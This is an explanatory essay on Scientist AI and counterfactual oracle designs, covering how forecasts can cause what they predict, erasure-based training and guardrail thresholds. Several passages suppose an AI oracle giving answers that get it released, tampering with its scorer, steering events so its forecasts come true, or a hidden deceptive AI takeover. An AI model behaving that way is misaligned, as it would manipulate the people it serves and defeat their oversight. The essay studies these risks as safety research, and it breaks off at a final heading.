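# Keeping a Scientist AI's answers independent of their own effects

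## What a Scientist AI is and how its answers can change what they describe

A Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that estimates how probable statements about the world are and pursues no goals. A user submits a statement, such as "this drug will treat this lung disease", and gets a probability back. The proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and colleagues, many of whom now work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes three uses for it: speeding up scientific research, checking other AI systems' planned actions, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely.

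The Scientist AI idea is a reaction to how developers train today's chatbots. A chatbot first learns to continue human text, and then learns to give answers that people approve of. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each stage can give a system goals nobody asked for, because imitation carries over human drives such as self-preservation, and reward for results teaches the system to pursue results. A system that only gives probabilities looks safer, but people act on those probabilities, so a forecast can help cause the event it predicts. A process that selects for accurate forecasts might therefore end up selecting for influence over events.

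### How the system gets from text to a probability

A *query* to a Scientist AI consists of a statement whose probability the user wants, usually written y, and any context the user takes as given, usually written x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, uses the example of rain in Montreal and gives an illustrative probability of 0.05. Here y is "it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and x might be empty or might be a piece of news, such as a warm front over Quebec the night before.

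The answer rests on a dataset of statements, each of which has to be true or false. Much of what people write is neither as it stands. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example "Hello!", which they turn into a fact by adding the speaker, as in "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" They call this step contextualization, and it sorts every record into one of two classes. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are entered as facts. Everything else is entered as a report that some source said something, with the place and date. For example, a weather station's reading counts as a fact about Montreal, but a columnist's remark that it always rains at New Year is recorded only as something the columnist said.

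In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 non-technical white paper, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would learn to repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would be trained on the same pages as records of what people said, so it would mostly learn about the people. It would still have to form a view on the shape of the Earth, because training explains each record using unobserved facts, and the design requires that these include whether the reported claim is true.

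The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the calculation starts from. The *posterior* is the result of updating those probabilities on the whole dataset. In a toy version of the rain question, there are only two theories of New Year's Day in Montreal, a wet theory on which the chance of rain is 0.5 and a dry theory on which it is 0.05. The prior gives each theory a weight of one half, so the prior probability of rain is 0.275. The dataset contains ten past New Year's Days, all without rain. The chance of such a run is about 0.001 on the wet theory and about 0.6 on the dry theory. The update lowers the wet theory's weight to roughly 0.002, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.051.

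In the real design, the theories are causal models, in effect programs that describe what causes what, and the prior would favour shorter programs. There are too many theories to weigh individually, so a neural network, the *Predictor*, learns to approximate the exact posterior, P_n(y | x), where n is the number of records. Its estimate is Q(y | x). The formal argument by Bengio and colleagues requires the training objective to have a single minimum, at the exact posterior. The prior and the dataset fully determine that posterior, so nothing that happens after the answers are given can change it. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor, and more computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior but does not correct the posterior itself. When LawZero's researchers call the Predictor honest, they mean that its outputs track the posterior and that no preference about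 outcomes distorts them.

The Predictor can answer in a single pass, which is fast but may give inconsistent results. It can also use intermediate statements proposed by another trained model, the Explainer. For the rain question, the Explainer might propose the warm front. The Predictor then estimates the probability of the front and the probability of rain with and without it, and the system averages the two rain probabilities, weighted by how likely the front is. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator. The Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next.

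The *scaffold*, which is ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor, determines what leaves the machine. To *release* an answer is to let it out where it can affect people. The released prediction, written Q̃, is either a number or the symbol "noprediction", which is a refusal. Unlike Q, which is an estimate inside a computer, Q̃ is an event in the world, with causes and effects like any other event.

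Before releasing an answer, the scaffold can run a check called the *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to estimate the harm its own answer could cause. LawZero gives the example of a user who submits the statement that steps X, Y and Z will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.55. The scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the user sees 0.55 and if the user sees nothing. In the example, the first of these estimates is 0.30, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". The formal version of the test uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks any release that would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. If the background risk were 0.01 (LawZero gives no figure), a rise to 0.30 would increase the log-odds by about 3.7. A Scientist AI as a whole therefore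 does respond to consequences, using estimates from the Predictor and a rule written in code that people can read.

### Forecasts that alter the thing forecast

Publishing a forecast of 0.05 doesn't affect Montreal's weather, but a forecast of an election can change the result, an example Bengio and colleagues used in 2025. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that several fields discovered it separately long ago, with sociologists calling it self-fulfilling prophecy and economists calling it reflexivity.

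Two invented cases make the effect easier to handle. In the bank example, a Scientist AI publishes a probability q that a certain bank will fail, and depositors read it. With no forecast, the bank's chance of failing is 0.10. A published q of 0.2 or less reassures people, and the true chance drops to 0.05. Above 0.2 they start to withdraw their money, and the true chance climbs in a straight line until it reaches 0.95 at q = 0.8, where it stays. With f(q) for the true chance of failure once q is public:

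- f(q) = 0.05 for q up to 0.2
- f(q) = 0.05 + 1.5 × (q − 0.2) for q between 0.2 and 0.8
- f(q) = 0.95 for q of 0.8 or more

In the outbreak example, publishing a forecast can change the probability it describes. If the published probability of a disease outbreak is below 0.5, or if there is no forecast, nobody takes precautions and the probability of an outbreak is 0.8. If the published probability is 0.5 or higher, people take precautions and the probability is 0.2. Suppose a well-informed Predictor correctly estimates that the probability would be 0.8 without a forecast. When the scaffold publishes that estimate, people take precautions and the probability falls to 0.2, so publishing the estimate makes it wrong by 0.6.

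Both cases make the system's task easier by assuming it knows the exact curve of the public's reaction. A real Predictor would also have to estimate that curve, usually from very little evidence.

### Three separate problems

There are at least three difficulties here, with different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved.

The outbreak forecast is simply inaccurate, and the error doesn't require a hidden goal or a fault in training. A system that reported the exact posterior for a world without forecasts would make the same mistake, because it doesn't distinguish the probability of an outbreak from the probability of an outbreak given that a forecast of 0.8 has been published. In their formal argument, Bengio and colleagues add this distinction by treating a release as an intervention that the scaffold sets from outside, and by requiring the Predictor to learn to answer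 queries about what would follow. The scaffold can then look for a number that would still be right after being released. The 2025 paper described a different approach, making predictions for an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. This gives the outbreak question a definite answer, 0.8, but people in the actual world would still find it wrong.

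In the bank example, a reassuring forecast keeps the bank sound and an alarming one sinks it, so either could come true and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Whoever or whatever selects the forecast therefore also selects whether the bank survives. If the trained network made the selection, it would depend on details of the network that no one has inspected, and the proposal exists to prevent that kind of hidden steering. Bengio and colleagues instead have the scaffold choose and require its criteria to be explicit and audited. One criterion they allow is to prefer the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm, which steers the outcome openly. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future, to try to avoid steering at all. The 2025 paper avoids the choice altogether by asking about an imagined world in which the answer has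 no effects and so cannot make itself true.

The remaining problem arises during training. LawZero illustrates it with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict Brazil's results. He can forecast a defeat and then throw the game. A Predictor could come to do something similar without planning to. Suppose developers release several versions of it and keep the one with the best record. A common way to score forecasts is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, with low scores better. A correct forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0475 on average, while a correct forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. So a version whose answers happened to make banks almost certain to fail would beat an equally truthful version whose answers left the banks' survival uncertain. The developers would keep the first version without intending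 or noticing its effect on the banks. After enough rounds of this, they would have selected a system whose answers make the world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariant training is designed to address this problem. Under it, developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its released answers. This rule also covers choosing among saved versions, so the contest just described would not be allowed. All scores must come from the fixed dataset.

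A Predictor trained under that rule can still produce the 0.8 forecast that goes wrong in the outbreak example. A scaffold that releases only numbers that would come true can still determine what happens to the bank. The most natural way to fix inaccuracy is to let the system learn from how its own forecasts turned out, but that brings back the training problem. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this last tension as a dilemma, because an estimator that ignores its own effects risks systematic error, while one that accounts for them may gain an incentive to make the world fit its answers. They propose asking only hypothetical questions in training, of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q?", for many values of q. They concede that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem, yet the outbreak forecast goes wrong precisely because it lacks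 such an answer.

### From the 2025 paper to the present

Bengio and his co-authors presented their case without equations in the original paper, published in February 2025. Their proposed safeguards included the imagined world, a training objective cut off from real-world interaction, and a guardrail that would withhold, for example, a forecast likely to sway an election. LawZero followed in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article of November 2026, gives $40 million, which may be the same money in Canadian dollars. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thought that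 scale was essential because a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

The white paper and the formal argument both date from 2026. The formal argument appeared in June, LawZero announced it on July 2, and the latest version is dated July 14. The central device had changed since the 2025 paper, which had the system predict for a world without its influence. In the formal argument, the system predicts what would follow from each possible release, and the scaffold chooses the release. The main theorem concerns something else, the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. It bounds that chance by the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly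 in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, limits the claim to hidden goals in the Predictor itself. The claim doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or any agent that someone builds on top of the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such an agent, an agentic Scientist AI, is the next step after the guardrail.

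As of November 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has built and tested a Predictor of this kind. The formal argument lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves the empirical checks to future work. LawZero also describes its experiments as proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scales. A full version would also take a lot of work because the formal design rules out starting from an existing language model, though its authors would accept experiments on a retrained language model as partial evidence.

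The closest outside test is *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026), which checked whether the probabilities given by seven ordinary, current language models fit together in the way that Scientist AI training is supposed to ensure. Potash asked each model, in separate calls, for the probability of a claim, the probabilities of each state of some hidden factor behind it, and the probability of the claim under each state. As in the warm-front calculation, the direct answer should equal the weighted average of the answers for each state. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps accompanied larger errors. Some of the coherence that LawZero wants is evidently available without its training method.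 But Potash's questions concerned things such as track records and inspection logs, where no answer could change the truth, so the results don't apply to the bank or outbreak cases. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

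## Training a predictor only on answers nobody reads

The 2025 paper describes an imagined world in which the system's answer affects nothing. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) had earlier proposed ensuring that some answers actually affect nothing, by having a machine delete them before anyone can read them. The proposal was for an *Oracle*, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions.

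They deliberately assumed the worst about the Oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it gives whichever answer gets the most reward, and at least one available answer would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Such an Oracle would give an escape answer to every question. Its operators could prevent this by switching it off before reading its answer, so that it couldn't be rewarded for escaping. But this would also remove any reward for being right, and with it the Oracle's incentive to give useful answers.

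### How erasure works

Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this by rewarding accuracy only on answers that people will never see. The Oracle commits to an answer, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Most of the time the operators shut the Oracle down with a reward of zero and read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure*. The answer then goes to an automated scorer and nowhere else. The scorer waits for the event, compares it with the answer and pays the reward, which is

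R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the quantity it describes, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true expected value. One example is a penalty equal to the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

In the outbreak example, the chance of an outbreak is 0.8 when nobody sees a forecast. An erased answer of o therefore has an average penalty of 0.8(1 − o)² + 0.2o², which simplifies to (o − 0.8)² + 0.16. The 0.16 is fixed, and the other term is zero when the Oracle answers 0.8. The calculation is this simple because nobody has read the answer, so the 0.8 stays the same whatever the Oracle answers.

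In the bank example, scoring published forecasts would give 0.05 and 0.95 the same average penalty, 0.0475. With erasure, the score no longer depends on which future the forecast brings about. The average penalty for a forecast o is then (o − 0.10)² + 0.09, so the only best answer is 0.10, the bank's chance of failing when there is no forecast.

Suppose people put 10,000 questions to the Oracle and the erasure rate is 1%. About 100 answers, give or take 20, go to the scorer, and people read the other 9,900. None of the 100 can affect its own score by influencing readers, because nobody reads it. Each of the 9,900 scores zero whatever it leads to, including the Oracle's escape.

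Training this way is slow and can do considerable harm. A frequency estimated from 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.04 when the true probability is 0.8. Only one answer in 100 is erased and scored, so collecting 10,000 scored answers would take a million questions, and collecting even 100 would take 10,000. If those 10,000 questions were all about outbreaks like the one in the example, people would go without a warning 100 times. Each missing warning raises the chance of an outbreak by 0.6, so the erasures would cause about 60 extra outbreaks. The operators could erase less often, but the Oracle would then learn more slowly.

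The other drawback is that the predictor learns what happens when nobody reads its answers, and people reading them can make them wrong. Publishing 0.10 for the bank reassures depositors and lowers the true chance to 0.05, an error of only 0.05. The error in the outbreak case is still 0.6. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this problem with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned profits ranging from 0 to 25. When the public saw them, each company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would usually have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6.

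The network trained only on erased predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. Under the formula, a network that has fully learned the unread profits underestimates every published profit by 30% of the unread figure, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if all the companies come up equally often. For the company that would have earned 6 if the prediction went unread, a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5, but the network could never learn to give it from erased cases. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict unread profits, but it isn't evidence about manipulation, because a network this simple couldn't have manipulated anyone under any scoring scheme.

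*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the safety argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer affects the first copy, but the reward depends only on the second. The answer therefore can't affect the reward through its readers, so there is no incentive to influence them.

### What the argument depends on

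The draw has to be random, and the Oracle must be unable to predict or influence it. Suppose the operators erased every hundredth answer. An Oracle that could keep count would earn full reward by being accurate on those answers, and the reward would not constrain the 99 in between, which are the ones people read. An Oracle that could influence the draw would gain by avoiding erasure, because under a squared penalty an erased answer scores at most zero, while an answer that isn't erased goes unscored and always earns zero.

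Erasure also has to be independent of the subject of the question. Suppose staff cancelled an erasure whenever the bank looked shaky, because they wanted to see the forecast. The scored answers would then all come from calm weeks. Suppose also that the bank's chance of failing was 0.02 in a calm week and averaged 0.10 over all weeks. An Oracle that couldn't tell calm weeks from shaky ones would learn to answer 0.02 instead of 0.10.

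Someone must still be able to observe the outcome after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only after reading a favourable answer, nobody tries it when the answer is erased, and the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with. The doctors would have to commit to running the trial anyway. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, since the first Oracle's score would then depend on how people reacted to the second one's answer.

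Finally, scores must come only from erased answers. If a fault let the scorer mark just 2% of the 9,900 published answers, it would add 198 scores that readers' reactions could affect, nearly twice the number from erased answers. Developers could also break this rule without a software fault. If they kept whichever version of the Oracle had the best public record, they would be rewarding published answers.

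Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth* Oracle, which doesn't use erasure. It picks from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and people read and score every answer it gives. The short list is meant to rule out a message that persuades someone to release the Oracle, but it doesn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, even a list containing only 0.05 and 0.95 would let the Oracle determine whether the bank survives. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

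### Wei Dai's reading

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the scheme in standard machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system adjusts itself to bring its outputs closer to known correct answers, called labels. In these terms, an erasure means that the current question has been selected for training, and the observed outcome is its label. People may look at the question when they produce the label, but the system's answer must not influence the label. The system keeps learning for as long as it is in use, so it can eventually adjust when the world changes.

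Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the same procedure under the name "counterfactual oversight" in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system has responded, people randomly choose a fraction of the cases to label. If the system can't predict which cases they will choose, it can't distinguish the cases it trains on from the cases people rely on. Christiano took this as a guarantee that a system that behaves well on the training cases will also behave well on the cases people rely on.

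Described this way, the design seems to need only labels that the system's answers couldn't have affected, not a system that reasons about alternative worlds. Deleting answers is one way to get such labels, and using records from before the system gave its first answer is another. The idea therefore also applies to a Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed dataset. Unlike random erasures, though, a fixed dataset doesn't keep supplying new labels, so it goes out of date.

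Wei Dai nevertheless thought it wrong or misleading to call the design "both safe and useful", as Armstrong and O'Rourke had. An Oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will control its reward, and start giving answers that suit them. An Oracle that can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something that has a human-like mind but different values. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than the score its designers specified, a failure known as an *inner alignment* problem.

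The discussion under the post was mostly about this last possibility. Wei Dai had written that tampering with the score couldn't happen if a secure machine merely measured the distance between answer and label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scorer is a physical machine, and that a capable enough system might find a way to interfere with it. Wei Dai came to agree there was a problem. As long as neither has had an opportunity to tamper, a system that minimises the real gap between answer and outcome behaves exactly like one that minimises the number the scorer records, so nobody can use training scores to distinguish them. Even a system that minimised the real gap might do so by breaking out and changing the outcome.

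A published answer earns no reward itself, but it can affect the rewards for later answers by changing the world in which they are scored. In the run of 10,000, publishing the answer to question 17 might make the economy easier to forecast by question 3,000, and so raise the reward for that later answer if the draw erases it. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that each question is a separate episode and that the Oracle maximizes reward only within the current one.

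Whether training produces an Oracle with such limited concerns depends on the training method. A commenter called Ofer described a method that randomises all of a system's settings whenever it fails a question and keeps them whenever it succeeds. Run for long enough, this would tend to leave a system that succeeds on every future question, including by making those questions easy. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, reduces the error on the current question and so should work against any system that does worse on that question for later gains. Ofer agreed but thought his worry still applied to evolutionary methods, which keep the systems that do well and discard the rest. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, thought training might still find systems that care about later questions more easily, even if nothing rewards them for caring.

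The rule for keeping or discarding systems matters as much as the rule for scoring answers, and consequence-invariant training is meant to constrain both.

### From erased answers to imagined ones

Users can't read answers that are really erased, so later proposals kept the reasoning without deleting real answers. One of them, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), confines erasures to the world model the system uses to work out its answer. Users can read every real answer, but the system calculates each one as if nobody would read it.

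Bengio and his co-authors did something similar in Section 3.7 of the 2025 paper, on how goals might emerge in a system that only answers questions. They cite Armstrong and O'Rourke for the point that such a system still acts on the world through its users. Their system trains on a fixed dataset, so they don't need to erase answers to get clean labels.

They use Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea in the query instead. The context x can include the assumption that the output has no influence, for example because the system deletes it immediately or because someone takes a specified mitigating action. These two assumptions can give different answers. A user could ask for the probability of an outbreak given that nobody ever sees the forecast, and the Predictor should return 0.8. The co-authors also advise leaving the AI out of the query where possible, and otherwise stating in x that the AI is disconnected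 from its environment.

This approach avoids most of the drawbacks of erasure. Nobody goes without a warning, and questions can be about things no one will ever be able to check. But the Predictor gets no sample of cases in which its answers went unread. It has to infer what would happen in such cases from its causal theories, and a mistake in those theories could go unnoticed.

An imagined deletion can also contradict the evidence, which a real one can't. The probability of y given x is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that x is true. With a 1% erasure rate, the divisor for "nobody read the answer" is 0.01, so the result is well defined. But if the dataset records that newspapers printed the outbreak forecast, and x states that nobody saw it, then x has probability zero given the data. The calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the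 formula.

Bengio and his co-authors treat this as a safety problem, because a hidden process inside the network could use the freedom to pick whichever number steers events. They therefore require queries to be consistent with the data. They also suggest a second instance of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could block the 0.8 but couldn't correct it for the precautions people would take, because it doesn't alter the first instance's answer.

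Whether the 0.8 needs correcting depends on what people want it for. A health agency deciding whether to act can use it as it is, because the agency needs to know what will happen if nobody does anything. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks generally want predictions that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. A hospital working out how many beds it will need after the warning has gone out needs the other figure, 0.2, which a query about an unread forecast won't supply.

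### Containing a system and training it in a box

In the formal argument of 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that they took inspiration from a different source, the "counter-factual disconnection" approach of Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. That phrase doesn't appear in the guidelines, which are mostly about computer security for laboratories that test advanced AI. The closest idea in them is to let an AI interact only with a virtual environment that contains as few clues as possible about the outside world. In the strictest version, all of the AI's computations would run inside a virtual world whose full description revealed nothing significant about the real one. Babcock and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove that a virtual world met this condition.

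A Scientist AI can't be disconnected in this way, because it has to learn about the real world in detail to predict it. Its designers instead disconnect its training signal from the effects of its own forecasts. The Predictor may learn that forecasts can cause bank runs, but a bank run caused by its own forecasts can't affect the training run that produced the Predictor.

The two approaches also make different assumptions about the AI they contain. Babcock and colleagues assume that a finished AI may already want to escape, copy itself or falsify its tests, so the barriers have to withstand an intelligent opponent. They were not optimistic about this, since every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They regarded containment as a tool for testing AI systems, not as a long-term solution. Bengio and colleagues propose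 to "train the AI within the box", and they expect that a system trained this way will almost certainly never form preferences. Their box applies only to training. Afterwards, the AI's answers go to users, subject to the scaffold's checks.

If that works, the Predictor won't try to get out, and the security of the box matters much less. If it fails and training produces a Predictor with goals of its own, a box around training won't restrain it, and the guardrail may not help because it relies on the same Predictor's estimates of harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument seems stronger on this point because they start from an Oracle that would escape if escaping earned it more reward. But they also assume that the Oracle pursues exactly the reward they specify, and training may not produce such an Oracle, which is the inner alignment problem. Both designs therefore depend on a claim about what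 kind of system training produces, and no rule about who reads the answers can establish that claim.

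## Choosing what happens instead when the answer is removed

Anyone who asks about a world without the system's answer must also say what happens instead. The system might work out an answer that nobody reads, or it might visibly decline to answer. A default figure or a random number might replace the answer. The operators might have switched the system off, or nobody might have built it. The chosen alternative is called the *null action*, and two null actions can give different probabilities for the same event. Bengio and colleagues mentioned several in 2025 but didn't choose one.

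### What depositors make of a missing forecast

In the bank example, the chance of failure is 0.10 when nobody publishes a forecast and nobody expects one. Suppose a Scientist AI has published a forecast every month for a year. If this month's page shows a refusal, depositors may suspect bad news, and their suspicion might raise the chance of failure to 0.40. If nobody updates the page, last month's reassuring forecast stays up and the chance is 0.05.

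| What takes the answer's place | What depositors see | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the system | No forecast, and they expect none | 0.10 |
| The system visibly declines | A refusal where they expected a number | 0.40 |
| The new answer goes unread, or the system is off | Last month's reassuring forecast | 0.05 |
| A default forecast of 0.5 | The number 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | Any number | 0.50 on average |

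The last figure is the average of f(q) over all values of q. A fifth of those values reassure depositors, a fifth make failure almost certain, and f(q) averages 0.50 over the rest.

The machine's state affects the chance of failure only through what depositors can see. They can't distinguish an answer locked in a drawer from a machine unplugged overnight, so the chance is the same for both. If the operators announce that they have unplugged the machine, the chance may be closer to 0.40. A user who specifies only that nobody reads the answer therefore leaves open what depositors were expecting, and the Predictor has to estimate it. If it weighted 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05 equally, it would return about 0.18, which is wrong in all three cases.

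The outbreak example is less sensitive to this choice. People take precautions only when they see a forecast of 0.5 or higher, so every kind of silence leaves the probability at 0.8. A default forecast of 0.5 would lower it to 0.2, and a random number would lower it to 0.5 on average.

Of these assumptions, "nobody ever built the system" changes the most history, even though it sounds the cleanest. Without the Scientist AI, a ratings agency might have published its own forecasts, or nervous depositors might have left the bank months ago. The Predictor has to work out a whole alternative year before it can answer a question about this month, and the 0.10 holds only if nothing else took the system's place.

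Researchers who measure the side effects of AI agents face a similar choice, because they need a *baseline*, a world without the agent's action to compare with the real one. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of that work, describes one baseline in which the agent has never acted and another in which it outputs something that counts as doing nothing, such as an empty string. For the bank, never acting gives 0.10, but an empty string on the forecast page could look like a refusal and give 0.40.

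Removing the action may also leave many possible worlds rather than one. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) uses simulated environments where chance and small disturbances can make two runs end very differently. It therefore samples many runs with the agent and many without, and compares the two sets of outcomes. A Scientist AI does something similar automatically, since a failure probability of 0.10 averages over all the ways the month could go.

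The right null action depends on the decision. An operator deciding whether to publish this month's forecast needs the 0.40, because depositors would see a refusal if it didn't publish. A parliament deciding whether to allow such forecasts at all needs something closer to the 0.10.

### How strange the imagined world is

A null action can also be so unusual that the Predictor draws unwanted conclusions from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for large language models that make predictions about the world. People steer such a model by *conditioning*, which means giving it an observation and having it predict what else would be true if that observation were real.

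Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model like this will take its own influence into account. The historical data it learned from contain no cases where its predictions had an effect, and none where they should have had one but didn't, so it gains nothing in training by either allowing for such effects or ignoring them. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that allows for its effects might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict. One remedy they consider is to condition on a world in which nobody ever sees the predictions.

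But people don't usually ignore a powerful predictor, and a good model's predictions will account for why they did. One possible reason is that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a takeover a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that people ignore the predictor with probability 1 in 2 if there has been a takeover and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Given that people ignored the predictor, the odds of a takeover are 0.0005 to 0.0001, or about 5 to 1, so an answer about the bank would mostly describe a bank in a world run by a hostile AI.

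This is dangerous for a language model because the text it predicts might be what the hostile AI would write. A Scientist AI returns a probability, so the more direct risk is a misleading number. A Scientist AI can also be given "nobody read the forecast" as a fact, whereas a language model has to infer it from an observation that someone could have faked, such as a news report. Even with these differences, a Scientist AI still needs an explanation for why nobody read the forecast.

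Hubinger and colleagues prefer a version in which people commit beforehand to ignore the prediction if a random number generator produces a particular number. This turns the erasure design into an assumption about the imagined world, namely that the number came up. If a takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the number comes up 1% of the time, the assumption leaves the chance of a takeover unchanged as long as nobody can influence the draw. If a hostile AI could rig the draw to produce the number and always did, the chance would rise to about 9%. Observations alone can't guarantee that the draw was fair, so assuming the number came up still makes a hidden deceptive AI look somewhat more likely.

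The people inside the imagined world might also notice an event that would be very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation. This would give them reason to suspect they are in a simulation, and they may behave differently. A single 1% draw is weak evidence, but a user who wanted a year without any weekly forecasts would have to assume 52 such draws in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10^104.

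Assuming that people ignore one system also leaves other AIs in place, and their forecasts might depend on what the ignored system would have said. Mostly for this reason, Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about worlds in which people ignore the output, and somewhat more hopeful about worlds with no powerful AI. Such a world might suit a question about how a research project would turn out. It suits the bank question less well, because the user wants to know about depositors who live among AI systems.

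They also consider asking only about the past, since a forecast can't affect earlier events. A user can ask about the period between the end of the training data and the construction of the model, but this limits the choice of questions. Alternatively, a user can supply recent data and ask about a past that differs from it, but the model may then stick too closely to what really happened. In both cases, the model might treat its own existence as a given and distort the imagined past to lead up to it. Asking only about the past also rules out questions about the future, such as a depositor's question about whether the bank will survive next month.

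A visible refusal is far less strange than any of these worlds. The scaffold can refuse on any ordinary day, and a dataset could contain evidence of how depositors react to a refusal.

### Comparing a release with a refusal

The formal argument of 2026 uses the refusal as its null action. When the scaffold considers releasing a number q, the guardrail compares that release with "noprediction", which is what the scaffold will actually output if it blocks q. Bengio and colleagues have the designers choose a harmful event H, such as the failure of the bank. They also include a context c, which typically contains the context of the user's query and can contain a history of earlier queries. The rise in harm is then

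rise = logit Q(H | c, q released) − logit Q(H | c, "noprediction")

where logit means the log-odds. If the difference is negative, the rise counts as zero. In both terms the release is something the scaffold sets from outside, so the refusal itself doesn't lead the Predictor to infer that the bank was already in trouble. Depositors may still infer it, and the Predictor has to allow for that.

Suppose the Predictor estimates a 2% probability of harm if the scaffold releases q and 1% if it refuses. The odds of harm are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, after a release and 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, after a refusal. The first is 2.02 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.02 is 0.70. The scaffold would block this release if the guardrail's threshold, α, were 0.5 and allow it if α were 1.

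A rise of 0.70 means the odds have roughly doubled, whatever they were before. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million is about the same rise as going from 50% to 67%. The rule is therefore strict about rare disasters, where a doubling adds little absolute risk, and more lenient where the background risk is already high.

This leniency causes trouble in the bank example. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 makes the true chance of failure 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The rise in log-odds is 2.20 when measured from 0.10, the chance with no forecast. It is 2.94 from the 0.05 of last month's reassuring forecast, but only 0.41 from the 0.40 that follows a visible refusal. With α at 1, the guardrail would block the forecast in the first two cases and allow it in the last, because a refusal that frightens people raises the baseline and so lets more alarming forecasts through.

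A refusal can itself frighten depositors who know the scaffold's rule. If 2% of forecasts are dangerous and the scaffold refuses only those, depositors can treat every refusal as a warning. The operators could weaken this signal by also refusing a random 18% of the harmless forecasts, so that only about one refusal in ten would involve a dangerous forecast, but they would lose nearly a fifth of their useful answers.

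Refusing never counts against the system under this rule, because a refusal compared with itself has a rise of zero. Some researchers who study side effects choose their baseline partly for this property. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, compares each of an agent's actions with doing nothing at that moment, so inaction carries no penalty. A Scientist AI that refused every query would score perfectly by this measure, regardless of what was lost because it didn't answer.

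### When silence costs lives

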